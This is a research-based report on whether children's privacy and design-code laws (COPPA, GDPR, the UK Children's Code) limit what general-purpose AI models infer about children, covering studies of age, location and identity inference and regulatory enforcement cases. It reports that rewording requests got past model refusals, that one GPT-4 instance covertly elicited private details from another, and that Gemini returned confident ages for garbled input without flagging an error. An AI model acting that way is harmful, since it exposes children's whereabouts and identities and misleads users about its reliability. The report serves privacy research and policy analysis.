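# Can children's privacy and design-code law limit what general-purpose AI models infer about children?

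## What do children's privacy and design-code laws require, and when does a general-purpose model touch a child's data?

Children's privacy law limits what organisations may do with information about people below a certain age. The best-known example is the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998 to protect children under 13. Design codes, a newer kind of rule, set out how online services that children are likely to use should be built, including their default settings. The first was the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code. Both COPPA and the Children's Code were designed with websites, apps, games and social networks in mind. These services learn about a child mostly from what the child types in or by recording what the child does.

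General-purpose multimodal models don't fit that description well. They handle text, images and often sound or video, and people can use them for many tasks that their developers never specified. From a photograph or a few sentences, they can often infer facts that nobody supplied, such as a child's age, school, whereabouts or health. The developer may never have dealt with that child. How far existing laws limit such inferences depends on wording that predates the technology.

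### COPPA: a parent's consent before collection

COPPA leaves most of the detail to the COPPA Rule, a regulation issued in 1999 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. When it last revised the rule, the FTC gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes (Federal Trade Commission, 2025). The current text is in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2013).

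The COPPA Rule binds operators, meaning those who run a commercial website or online service and collect or keep personal information from or about its users. It applies to an operator whose service is directed to children, which the FTC judges from factors such as subject matter, cartoon characters, music, advertising and evidence about the audience. It applies to any other operator only if that operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting or holding personal information from a child. A service for the general public can therefore have many users under 13 and no duties to them under COPPA, as long as it does not know that it is dealing with a child. A "mixed audience" service is directed to children but does not target them as its main audience. It may ask visitors their age and apply the Rule only to those who say they are under 13.

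An operator covered by the Rule must tell parents what it collects and why, both in a notice on the service and in one sent directly to them. With a few exceptions, it must then obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects anything. Parents can give this consent by signing a form, making a card payment that notifies the account holder, calling trained staff, or having their identity document checked. Since the 2025 revision, the operator also needs separate consent to share a child's information with third parties, unless the service depends on sharing it. Parents may later see what the operator holds, have it deleted, and forbid further collection.

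Some COPPA duties apply regardless of parental consent. An operator may not require a child to disclose more information than is reasonably needed to take part in a game, prize offer or other activity. It may keep the information only as long as the original purpose requires, and the Rule now forbids indefinite retention. The FTC can seek civil penalties for violations. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, according to *Children's Privacy*, an overview by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group.

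How much of this applies to a model depends on how the Rule defines "personal information" and "collection". Personal information includes names, addresses, telephone numbers, cookies and similar identifiers, street-level location and, since 2025, face templates and other biometric identifiers. A photograph, video or recording that contains a child's image or voice also counts on its own. A final catch-all covers information about the child or the parents that the operator "collects online from the child and combines with an identifier". Collection means gathering personal information "from a child by any means", which includes prompting a child to submit it and tracking a child passively. The words "from a child" matter when a model infers facts, because an inferred fact may not have been gathered from the child. The FTC had to consider this difficulty when it revised the Rule.

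### Data protection law and the Children's Code

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, apply more broadly, protecting adults as well as children. They define personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and processing as almost anything done with that data, including collecting, storing and analysing it. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the controller and has most of the duties.

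A controller needs a lawful ground for processing personal data, and consent is only one of several. It must tell people about the processing, stick to the purposes it has specified, and hold no more data than those purposes need. People can ask to see their data, correct it and, in many circumstances, have it erased. Before any high-risk processing, the controller must carry out an impact assessment, a written study of the risks.

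Recital 38, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, states that children "merit specific protection", especially where organisations use their data for marketing or to build profiles of them. If a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to process the child's data, a parent must give that consent for children under 13 in the UK and under 16 in the EU, though member states may lower the EU threshold to 13. A company that relies on another ground, such as its legitimate interests, does not need a parent's consent but must be able to justify the processing against the child's interests. Parental consent is central to COPPA, but European law requires it only in limited cases.

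The Children's Code adds to this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, wrote it at Parliament's direction, and services have had to conform since September 2021. The full text, the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), contains 15 standards. One calls for high-privacy defaults, meaning settings that give a child the most protective option unless someone deliberately changes them. Others call for location tracking and profiling to stay switched off unless the provider has a compelling reason. The ICO states that the Code covers data a service infers about a child as well as data it collects directly.

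The Code sets out what the ICO expects of a company that claims to comply with existing law. It is "not a new law", according to the official business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* (2026), but ignoring it is risky because the ICO and the courts must take it into account. For unlawful processing of children's data, the ICO can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

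The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since put part of the Code's thinking into statute. When a controller chooses technical and organisational measures for an online service that children are likely to access, it must consider how best to protect and support them, and must allow for their different needs at different ages. The duty took effect on 5 February 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the ICO thinks an organisation that already complies with the Code will probably satisfy the new duty.

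The Code covers more children than COPPA because it defines a child as anyone under 18. It also covers more companies. ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code* counts most for-profit online services, including foreign ones, as potentially in scope if children are likely to use them. This applies even when the company doesn't target children or know of any child users.

More fundamentally, COPPA relies on parents to protect their children by reading a notice and agreeing or refusing. The ICO doubted that parents and children can make informed choices of this sort, because in practice their only alternative is often not to use the service. The Code therefore requires the provider to make the product suitable beforehand. The provider must establish which users are children with a degree of certainty that matches the risk, or give every user the protections meant for children.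 Several US states have adopted their own design codes, and EPIC observes that state laws now regulate areas COPPA does not cover, such as platform design and the treatment of teenagers. Technology companies have challenged most of the state children's laws in court.

### How a model reaches people, and how many of them are children

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text, images and other material, much of it from the public web. Who sees a user's messages depends largely on where the file is stored.

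With a hosted chatbot, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and everything a user types or uploads goes to those servers. Developers also sell access through an interface that lets other companies build on the model. A homework app, for example, can send a pupil's question to the developer's servers and show the reply under the app's own name, so the developer receives the content, often without knowing who the pupil is. With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with a good enough computer can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. Google does all three. It hosts the Gemini chatbot, sells access to the models behind it, and publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma.

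So AI developers do collect data from children through hosted chatbots, which many children use, and the common claim that they never do is true only of downloadable models. The latest survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published on 24 November 2026 as *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the online-safety educators Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of the child users, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, from the trade publication Telecompaper, adds that 35% of child users do so every day and that 64% of adults had used one. However, it gives the 81% for ages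 11 to 17, so the figure is less certain for the youngest children.

Many American children in the age group that COPPA protects have used AI chatbots or companions. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. In the survey, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used AI at least weekly.

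These numbers matter more under UK law than under COPPA. In the UK, a large chatbot provider would struggle to argue that children are unlikely to access its service. Under COPPA, the same provider can point to its minimum age, and a national survey probably doesn't give it actual knowledge about any particular account. A company that invites young children to use its service can't rely on that defence. EPIC notes that Google did so in 2025, when it began offering Gemini to under-13s.

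### Collecting a fact and inferring one

Suppose a girl asks a chatbot for help with fractions and mentions that she is in Year 6. The company has collected her message. She has not given her age, but Year 6 pupils in England are 10 or 11, so the model can pitch its explanation at a ten-year-old. Her age is an inference, a new fact drawn from other information. If the company saves it, it becomes inferred data.

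A company can collect a child's message asking for help with a sum and use it only to work out the answer, without inferring anything about the child. A model can also infer a child's age while running on a computer its developer has no connection to, in which case the developer has collected nothing.

Where the inferred fact ends up also matters. The chatbot may state the girl's age in its reply, the company may store it in a profile that shapes later conversations, or the guess may only change the vocabulary of one answer without being recorded. Rules about keeping, disclosing and deleting information work well enough on a stored profile, but it is much harder to see what a parent could ask a company to delete when the guess was never recorded.

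### One photograph, four cases

A photograph might show a nine-year-old girl at her school gate, wearing a green sweatshirt with the school's crest. There is a bus stop behind her, and an inhaler is sticking out of the side pocket of her rucksack. The picture has no caption or name, but it holds clues to her age, her school, the part of town she is in most weekdays and possibly her asthma. A model might come to process it in four ways.

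| Case | How the photograph reaches the model | Does the developer receive it? | Does it come from the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The child as user | The girl uploads it to a hosted chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The child in another person's upload | An adult uploads it to a hosted chatbot | Yes | No |
| 3. Local use of a downloadable model | Someone analyses it on their own computer | No | The developer gets nothing from anyone |
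| 4. The child in the training data | The developer scrapes it from a public web page | Yes, among millions of others | Not directly |

If the girl uploads the picture herself, the developer is collecting personal information from a child online, because the COPPA Rule counts a child's image as personal information. On a chatbot meant for under-13s, a parent must have consented first. The Rule lets an operator answer a child's spoken request without prior consent if it collects nothing else and deletes the recording at once, but it has no such exception for photographs. On a general chatbot that bars under-13s, whether the Rule applies depends on whether the company has actual knowledge that the user is under 13. That test is awkward to apply here, because the model may be able to infer that the user is about nine when no employee has any idea. Data protection law is easier to apply. The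 photograph is personal data about the girl, the company will normally be a controller, and the Children's Code applies because children are likely to use the service.

If the girl's uncle uploads the same photograph instead, the company receives the same file and the model can draw the same conclusions from it. But COPPA seems not to apply, because nobody has collected anything from a child. The Federal Trade Commission supported this reading in a 2025 notice, where it wrote that an operator who learns a visitor's age from a source other than the child is not collecting personal information under the Rule. The Commission was discussing age checks, however, so its statement does not settle the question for photographs.

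The photograph's status under the GDPR does not depend on who sent it. Article 14 covers what a controller must tell people when it gets their data from someone else, although it is hard to see how a chatbot company would inform a girl whose name it does not know. If the uncle uses another firm's app built on the model, that firm receives the picture too, and the two companies have to establish which of them is responsible for what.

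If a model is downloadable, a stranger can save the photograph from a social media page and question the model about it on a laptop without any data going back to the developer. The developer has collected nothing under any definition, yet this may be the most worrying of the four uses. Any legal duty would have to fall on the stranger, or on the developer for how it built and released the model, and COPPA's notice and consent rules do not apply in either case.

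A developer may collect a child's data for training before its model has any users. Schools post pictures on public pages, and a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may copy the girl's photograph. By storing it, the developer is processing her data under the GDPR. COPPA is again harder to apply, because the crawler took the file from a web server rather than from the girl. The COPPA Rule also covers a service that knows it is collecting information directly from the users of another, child-directed site, but it isn't clear that copying a finished page counts as direct collection.

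Each training image changes a model's weights slightly, and most of what the model keeps is general, such as what a school crest looks like or how tall nine-year-olds tend to be. One girl's picture may therefore help the model infer another child's age or school years later from a photograph the developer never held.

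## What can a general-purpose model infer about a child?

A model can infer facts about a girl from a photo of her at the school gate without looking her up in a database or matching her face to another picture. Her build and face suggest an age. The crest on her sweatshirt may include a name or a local emblem, the bus stop may carry an operator's colours, and the trees and brickwork may be more typical of some regions than others. Few of these clues are conclusive alone. The model combines them with general knowledge from its training, such as what primary schools look like in different countries, and gives the answer that fits best.

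Models can also infer unstated facts from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". The writer never names a city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that it was Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

It is hard to say which detail in a photograph is private, because the clues add up. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) grades visual details by how much they reveal. A face can identify someone on its own, other details do so only in combination, and the rest is harmless context. Several photographs of the same person reveal more than one does, so a parent who posts one every week keeps adding clues.

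### Face recognition, memorisation and profiling

Face recognition software finds a person's name by comparing measurements of their face with a store of labelled faces. What the model does at the school gate is usually called attribute inference. It needs no earlier picture of the girl and produces facts about her rather than a name. The model could guess her school just as well if she had her back to the camera.

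Models can also repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal information. Staab's group point out that this risk is limited to what the training data contains, whereas a model can draw inferences from anything a user supplies. They checked their own test material for memorised text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Inferences about places can rely on memorised facts. A model may well have memorised what a particular school's crest looks like, but the link between that school and this girl is new. Researchers have paid far more attention to memorisation than to inference. *Position* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models deals with indirect inference.

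A chatbot that remembers past conversations can build up a profile of its user over months, and other people may be able to extract that information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, cites work in which researchers recovered private information from the memory of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) by querying it. Attribute inference needs no such history, since one photograph from a stranger is enough. If a service saves what its model infers, those inferences could be extracted too.

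### The first measurements

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test on text. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and labelled eight attributes by hand: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked nine models to infer the same attributes. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was right 86% of the time for location and 78% for age. The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model does the work 240 times as fast at a hundredth of the cost.

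The labels came from people who read the same comments and could also use search engines and see the forum names. The score therefore measures the model's agreement with careful human readers, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels or the model's answers were right. Some comments stated the fact outright, so the model had little to infer in those cases.

A year later, the same ETH Zurich laboratory studied images in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected Reddit pictures that mostly showed rooms and belongings instead of people. They labelled eight attributes, including where the poster lived and where the picture was taken, and dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted, which left 554 labels. Of the seven models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored highest,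 at 77.6%, and the best model with published weights reached 66.4%. Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, worth about $1,400 in wages, while GPT-4V processed the set in five minutes for $12.

GPT-4V still scored 76.4% on pictures in which no part of a person was visible. Cropping out or blurring a child in a photograph therefore removes only some of the information a model can use. The age results need more caution because the labels were age ranges, and a guess counted as correct if it overlapped the labelled range by more than half. GPT-4V managed this 74% of the time, but that figure is little help in judging whether it could tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

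In both studies, the more capable models were better at inferring personal facts. Tömekçe and colleagues conclude that developers may find it hard to suppress this skill without losing useful abilities, because they improve together. Their results also suggested that the figures would rise as models improved, and the figures for photographs have since risen.

### Where a photograph was taken

In April 2025, ChatGPT users made a game of uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners and asking where they were taken. The answers were often right. Later that year, in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four photograph collections after removing the location data from the image files. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of pictures within a kilometre in a collection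 that resembles social-media posts. About 85% of that collection contains visible text, such as a shop sign. On ordinary street views from around the world, it came within 100 kilometres only 11.6% of the time.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, many of them staged selfies and pictures of private houses, and compared how well 13 models and 268 ordinary people recruited online could locate them. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define sensitive location data. Leaving out Anthropic's Claude models, which seldom answered, the reasoning models were precise about twice as often as the people. Still, their single best guess was precise in only about 12% of cases, and they did worse on private homes than on portraits taken in public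 places. The researchers also found nothing in the models that kept them from using private details as clues.

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures on how accurately models locate photographs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of 500 dashboard-camera pictures from 18 European cities within 500 metres of their true location, and 74.4% within ten kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 placed 11.4% within 500 metres. Computer-vision researchers have used the dataset these pictures come from since 2016, so the models may have seen some of them in training. On 200 street photographs from cities around the world, Gemini 3 Flash placed 14.5% within 500 metres, though it had matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on the European set.

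| Photographs | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling social-media posts, most with visible text | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km | Grainge and colleagues |
| Street views from around the world | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% within 100 km | Grainge and colleagues |
| Staged pictures in California, many at homes | GPT-5, allowed three guesses | 22% within 564 m | Luo and colleagues |
| Dashboard-camera pictures from 18 European cities | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% within 500 m | Jin and colleagues |
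| Street photographs from 20 cities worldwide | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% within 500 m | Jin and colleagues |

The kind of picture matters at least as much as the model. None of these collections consists of school photographs, but the social-media set contains distinctive details of the same sort as a crest or a bus stop, which an anonymous stretch of road lacks. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found that a revealing caption also raised accuracy substantially on Korean street scenes, and that the kind of input mattered more than the size of the model.

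General-purpose models have now overtaken systems built specially to locate photographs. The specialised systems learn from, or search through, large collections of reference photographs. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in four of the five standard tests they examined, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from people who had also contributed to the reference collection, so a system could succeed by matching a photographer's other pictures. When the researchers removed this overlap from the largest test, three specialised systems named the right country 27 to 39 percentage points less often. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which use no reference collection, rose to first and second place. Earlier rankings had therefore made general-purpose models look like the smaller privacy risk.

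### How old the child is

Models are less reliable at inferring age, on which most children's privacy law depends. They do fairly well with faces. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on cropped portraits, with no special training in the task. The models were a strong baseline, although a purpose-built estimator made smaller errors on every dataset. *VLAgeBench* (2026) reports a similar test of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One of its measures counts any guess within five years as correct, so a guess of 14 for a nine-year-old would count.

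Voices give weaker results, though here researchers did use real children's data. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 278 American children, aged 5 to about 11, to audio models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. They asked the models whether each speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. Depending on the model and the recording, 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers put the child over 13. The estimates rose with the children's real ages, so the models were detecting some sign of age. But on one set of short clips, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 1.5 years on average, while answering "seven" every time would have been off by only 1.1.

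The models did much worse when they had only written transcripts of the same speech. The Google and OpenAI models each judged more than half of the children aged about 8 to 11 to be over 13. During the study, a fault in a software library also scrambled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which received an unreadable string of characters in place of each child's voice. Gemini still returned ages, averaging 36.8, and described small children as having mature adult voices, with nothing in its output to show that anything had gone wrong.

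Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found a similar bias towards adulthood when models judged age from writing. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness, and the youngest wrote the most formal answer. When six models had to match the answers to the ages, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, while three of the others did no better than chance but reported 73% to 88% confidence. When Lee asked for estimates without listing the ages, no model came close to the 17-year-old's age more than a third of the time. The models made this mistake because they treated formal, hesitant prose as a sign of age, though three texts chosen because they defy expectations can't show how often it happens.

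Longer conversations give a model more evidence to draw on. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 8,328 controlled dialogues in Chinese to test whether a model can tell from weak hints that it is talking to a minor. On two measures of accuracy, the paper's system, which makes the model cite evidence from the dialogue for its conclusion, scored six to eight percentage points higher than asking the model directly.

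A model can adjust its answers for a probable child without being told the user's age or instructed to estimate it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask a chatbot, and used a second model to score how suitable the answers were for a child. When the wording hinted that a child was asking, scores rose by between 8.6% and 46.8%. Stating an age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%.

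### Family and health

Jin and colleagues also tested whether models can tell how people in a picture are related. They took 454 photographs containing 1,109 labelled pairs of people and offered six options: friends, family, couple, professional, commercial or no relationship. Four models from Google and OpenAI chose correctly between 67.5% and 73.1% of the time. Always choosing "professional", the most common label, would have been correct about 36% of the time. Only 109 of the pairs were relatives, so the result is weak evidence about families. The test also did not cover things a parent might worry about more, such as a separation or a child being in care.

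Pictures seem to improve a model's inferences most when the attribute is visible. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used invented profiles covering 12 attributes. Several models identified a person's sex more than 95% of the time from text and images together, but much less reliably from text alone.

The experiments offer the least evidence about health. Neither of the ETH Zurich studies scored any medical condition, and Tömekçe's group left out mental health and race on ethical grounds. A model that can recognise an inhaler can easily infer asthma from it, but these studies don't show how often that inference would be correct. The rucksack might belong to the girl's brother, or she might be using the inhaler for a temporary illness. If someone used the inference to decide whether to admit or insure her, a wrong one could harm her as much as a right one.

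### Models that can search the web

A model may infer from a photograph alone that a child attends a certain kind of school in a certain region. Many chatbots can now also search the web while they answer, so they can compare that description with public pages and may find the child's name.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured this with adults in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and gave an agent a description of each person with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers acknowledge that these users are easier to find than most people because they had never tried to hide. The agent also appears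 to have identified 9 out of 33 from published interviews with scientists whose identities the publisher had tried to protect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, started instead with a name and an affiliation. Their agent assembled a profile from public sources in under ten minutes for less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts in it were correct. They distinguish what an ordinary search finds, what a model infers from a single document, and what an agent can learn only by combining several sources. They say much of the raw material comes from organisations that publish it for good reasons, such as a university announcing its scholarship winners. Schools and sports clubs publish similar information about children.

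### What carries over from adults to children

These experiments rest mainly on adults, street scenes or invented material. The exceptions are the speech recordings, the 17-year-old's exam answer and some children's faces in the public photograph collections used to test age estimation. The papers rarely discuss why, but their precautions with adults' data suggest the reason. Researchers need the true answers to score a model's inferences, and a file of real people's homes, ages and incomes is dangerous in itself. Both ETH Zurich teams refused to publish their labelled data or let outside contractors see it. Lermen and colleagues chose not to try to identify Reddit or Hacker News users who were really anonymous. A comparable file on children would be more dangerous, and few ethics committees would be likely to approve it. The neglect extends beyond test data. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues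 (2026) observe in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* that academic work on privacy in language models has concentrated on general-purpose systems rather than applications for children.

The location results should carry over best to children, because a model locates a photograph by its background, which is the same whether the person in front of it is an adult or a child. The age results should not be applied to children. Lee's exam answers and the speech transcripts both indicate that models tend to overestimate young people's ages, and an error of two or three years matters far more at 11 than at 40.

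The evidence is mixed on how much a model can infer from a child's text. The Reddit profiles averaged about 11 comments each, on subjects such as commuting and work, which children write about less. But children may volunteer more. Addae and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots designed to seem friendly can encourage children to give away personal details. Staab's group tested an extreme version of this by having one copy of GPT-4 chat pleasantly while secretly trying to find out its partner's location, age and sex. The partner was a second copy of GPT-4, playing an invented person and instructed not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the first copy still got 59.2% of the answers right. No real person took part, but a child would probably be less guarded than a model instructed to withhold the information.

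Of these results, those from web searches apply least well to children. A working adult has employers, publications and professional profiles that a search can find, while a nine-year-old mostly appears on pages made by other people. Searches would be less likely to succeed for many children, though possibly not for a child whose school and relatives often post about them.

### Refusals

Developers train hosted models to decline some requests, which is the most obvious way to limit inference at the source. In the 2023 text study, refusals were rare. Google's models declined 10.7% of requests and Anthropic's 2.8%, and Google's refusals often seemed to be triggered by upsetting subjects in the comments rather than by the privacy question. A year later, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of plainly worded questions about pictures. When the researchers reworded the request, refusals fell to 1.2% and accuracy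 rose from 20.6% to 76%.

Later models differ widely in how often they answer. In the tests by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable answer 61% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same month, nearly always answered. Claude models seldom gave a location in the California study, but earlier Claude models answered almost every question in Grainge's tests. The questions differed between the two studies, so the difference in Claude's results may be due as much to wording as to policy.

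Refusal rates can also change. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced one of its audio models in the middle of the study of children's voices. The old version had refused to say whether the speaker was over 13 for 94% of the clips in one collection and almost none in the other. The new version refused on all 924 attempts. A company that had built a product on the model would have had no say in the change. Refusals also don't protect anyone from the best downloadable models. Tömekçe and colleagues found in 2024 that these were already accurate enough that better safeguards on commercial models would not be sufficient.

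### Anonymised text and edited photographs

The other defence is to remove the clues before a model sees them, but standard tools do this poorly. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through commercial software that blanked out names, places, dates, ages and organisations. The software removed every place name it could detect but left regional slang and local habits, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 points where a comment had stated the fact directly, but by under eight on the hardest cases.

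Photographs show the same pattern. Blurring all the visible text in the European street pictures only lowered the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro located to within 500 metres from 40.2% to 37.6%. In VeilLens, the tool that Jin and colleagues built, one model lists the details that could give the location away, an image generator repaints them, and the tool checks the result and repeats if necessary. This lowered the share to 14.6%, compared with 17.4% for OpenAI's general image editor given the same goal. On the relationship test, where the tool hid the faces of the people concerned, accuracy fell below 7% for every model. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) describes another method, which alters an image while keeping its appearance close to the original. On a set of 522 pictures altered this way, models successfully answered fewer than 25% of private questions but still handled more than 88% of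 ordinary ones.

These are large reductions, but roughly one street picture in seven could still be located to within 500 metres after editing. The person sharing the picture must also choose to use the tool and accept an edited version. In a trial with 25 people, participants preferred the edited version in 106 of 150 choices, and about half said they would be willing to use the tool. Most parents have never heard of such software, and it cannot protect copies that are already online. As built, VeilLens first sends the unedited photograph to GPT-5.

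## What did regulators punish when they enforced these laws against platforms?

Refusals and photo-editing tools give children only patchy protection from a model's inferences, so it matters what regulators will punish. Regulators have enforced children's privacy law against social networks, video sites, games, toys and apps, but have brought only a few recent cases against AI chatbot companies.

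American and European cases carry different weight as evidence. The FTC usually settles with the company, which pays and accepts an order, normally without admitting anything. The public therefore learns what the government alleged but not whether a court would have agreed. The ICO and Ireland's Data Protection Commission issue reasoned decisions, which companies can challenge.

### Collecting data without a parent's consent

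In September 2019, Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC and $34 million to the state of New York. YouTube had collected cookies and similar identifiers, not names, from people watching channels made for children, and had used them to target advertising without telling parents. It described itself as a service for a general audience and told one advertising company that it had no users under 13, while presenting itself to toy makers as a leading way to reach young children. The FTC treated each children's channel as a child-directed service and YouTube as a company that knowingly collected data from the channel's viewers. The order required YouTube to obtain parents' consent before collecting children's data and to build a system for channel owners to mark their videos as made for children.

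Disney's case, announced in September 2025, arose from that labelling system. Disney had often labelled whole channels instead of individual videos, so some of its children's videos had the wrong label. YouTube then collected data from the children watching and showed them targeted advertising, and Disney shared in the revenue. Disney agreed to pay $10 million and to review whether its videos should carry the children's label. It can stop the reviews if YouTube adopts technology that determines the ages of all its users. The FTC was therefore willing to accept an age estimate for every viewer as a substitute for labelling the videos.

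In the same week, the FTC announced a much smaller case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. Android users had to turn on location sharing to control the robot from the app, and another company's software inside the app sent the children's precise location to servers in China. The FTC held Apitor responsible for what that software collected. It set a penalty of $500,000, suspended because Apitor could not pay, and ordered the company to ensure that any outside software it uses complies with COPPA. The same reasoning would matter to a homework app that passes pupils' messages to a model developer.

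### TikTok's settlement and the decree of 2019

TikTok's American case began with Musical.ly, a video app that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, bought and turned into TikTok. In February 2019 Musical.ly paid $5.7 million, the FTC's largest children's privacy penalty at the time. The FTC said the company knew young children were using the app and collected their names, email addresses and other details without asking their parents.

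The company also accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree required it to comply with COPPA from then on, take down every video made by a user under 13, and either destroy the data it had wrongly collected or obtain parents' consent for it (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). Some of the company's reporting and record-keeping duties run until 2029 (AsiaOne, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*).

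The US Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance in 2024, alleging that they had broken both COPPA and the decree. According to Biometric Update's *US sues TikTok for alleged violations of kids privacy court order*, the government alleged that the companies had knowingly let millions of children under 13 open accounts on a service meant for older users, collected extensive data from them, and failed to delete accounts when parents asked. Ortutay (2026) reports in *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy* that the government also accused the companies of leaving accounts open even when they knew the users were under 13.

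The parties announced a $400 million settlement on 21 August 2026. TikTok admitted no wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was to pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 decree. The Justice Department supported ending it, saying that TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices since 2024. Sasipornkarn (2026) notes in *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case* that the department did not specify any action against TikTok apart from the payment. Constantin points out that the last $100 million may be a bonus the government negotiated for something it was willing to give, or it may mean that TikTok valued its freedom from court supervision at about seventeen times the original penalty.

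Judge George Wu in Los Angeles, who had to decide whether to end the decree, wrote in a tentative ruling on 18 September that the court could not tell whether the settlement was a "durable remedy" without more details. At the hearing three days later, he declined to end the decree merely because the government had asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the $400 million deal itself. Law360's account fits the terms announced in August better, because the $300 million did not depend on the decree. No later ruling seems to have changed this by early December 2026, so the decree presumably still binds TikTok.

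COPPA was also part of a much larger case. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over claims by 47 states, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, calls the promised changes sweeping. The settlement is a poor guide to what a COPPA violation costs, because the states also sued under their own statutes and the trial was mainly about whether the platforms were addictive to teenagers.

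### Keeping recordings and learning from them

A company can have a parent's consent and still break COPPA by keeping the data too long. In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings from its assistant, Alexa, indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it kept some of the written transcripts. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million.

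Amazon said the recordings helped it improve speech recognition, among other uses. Children pronounce words and build sentences differently from adults, so a large collection of their speech is valuable for training. Three FTC commissioners responded in a joint statement that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law". The order required Amazon to delete children's inactive profiles, along with certain recordings and location data, and barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. It did not require Amazon to delete the speech models it had already trained.

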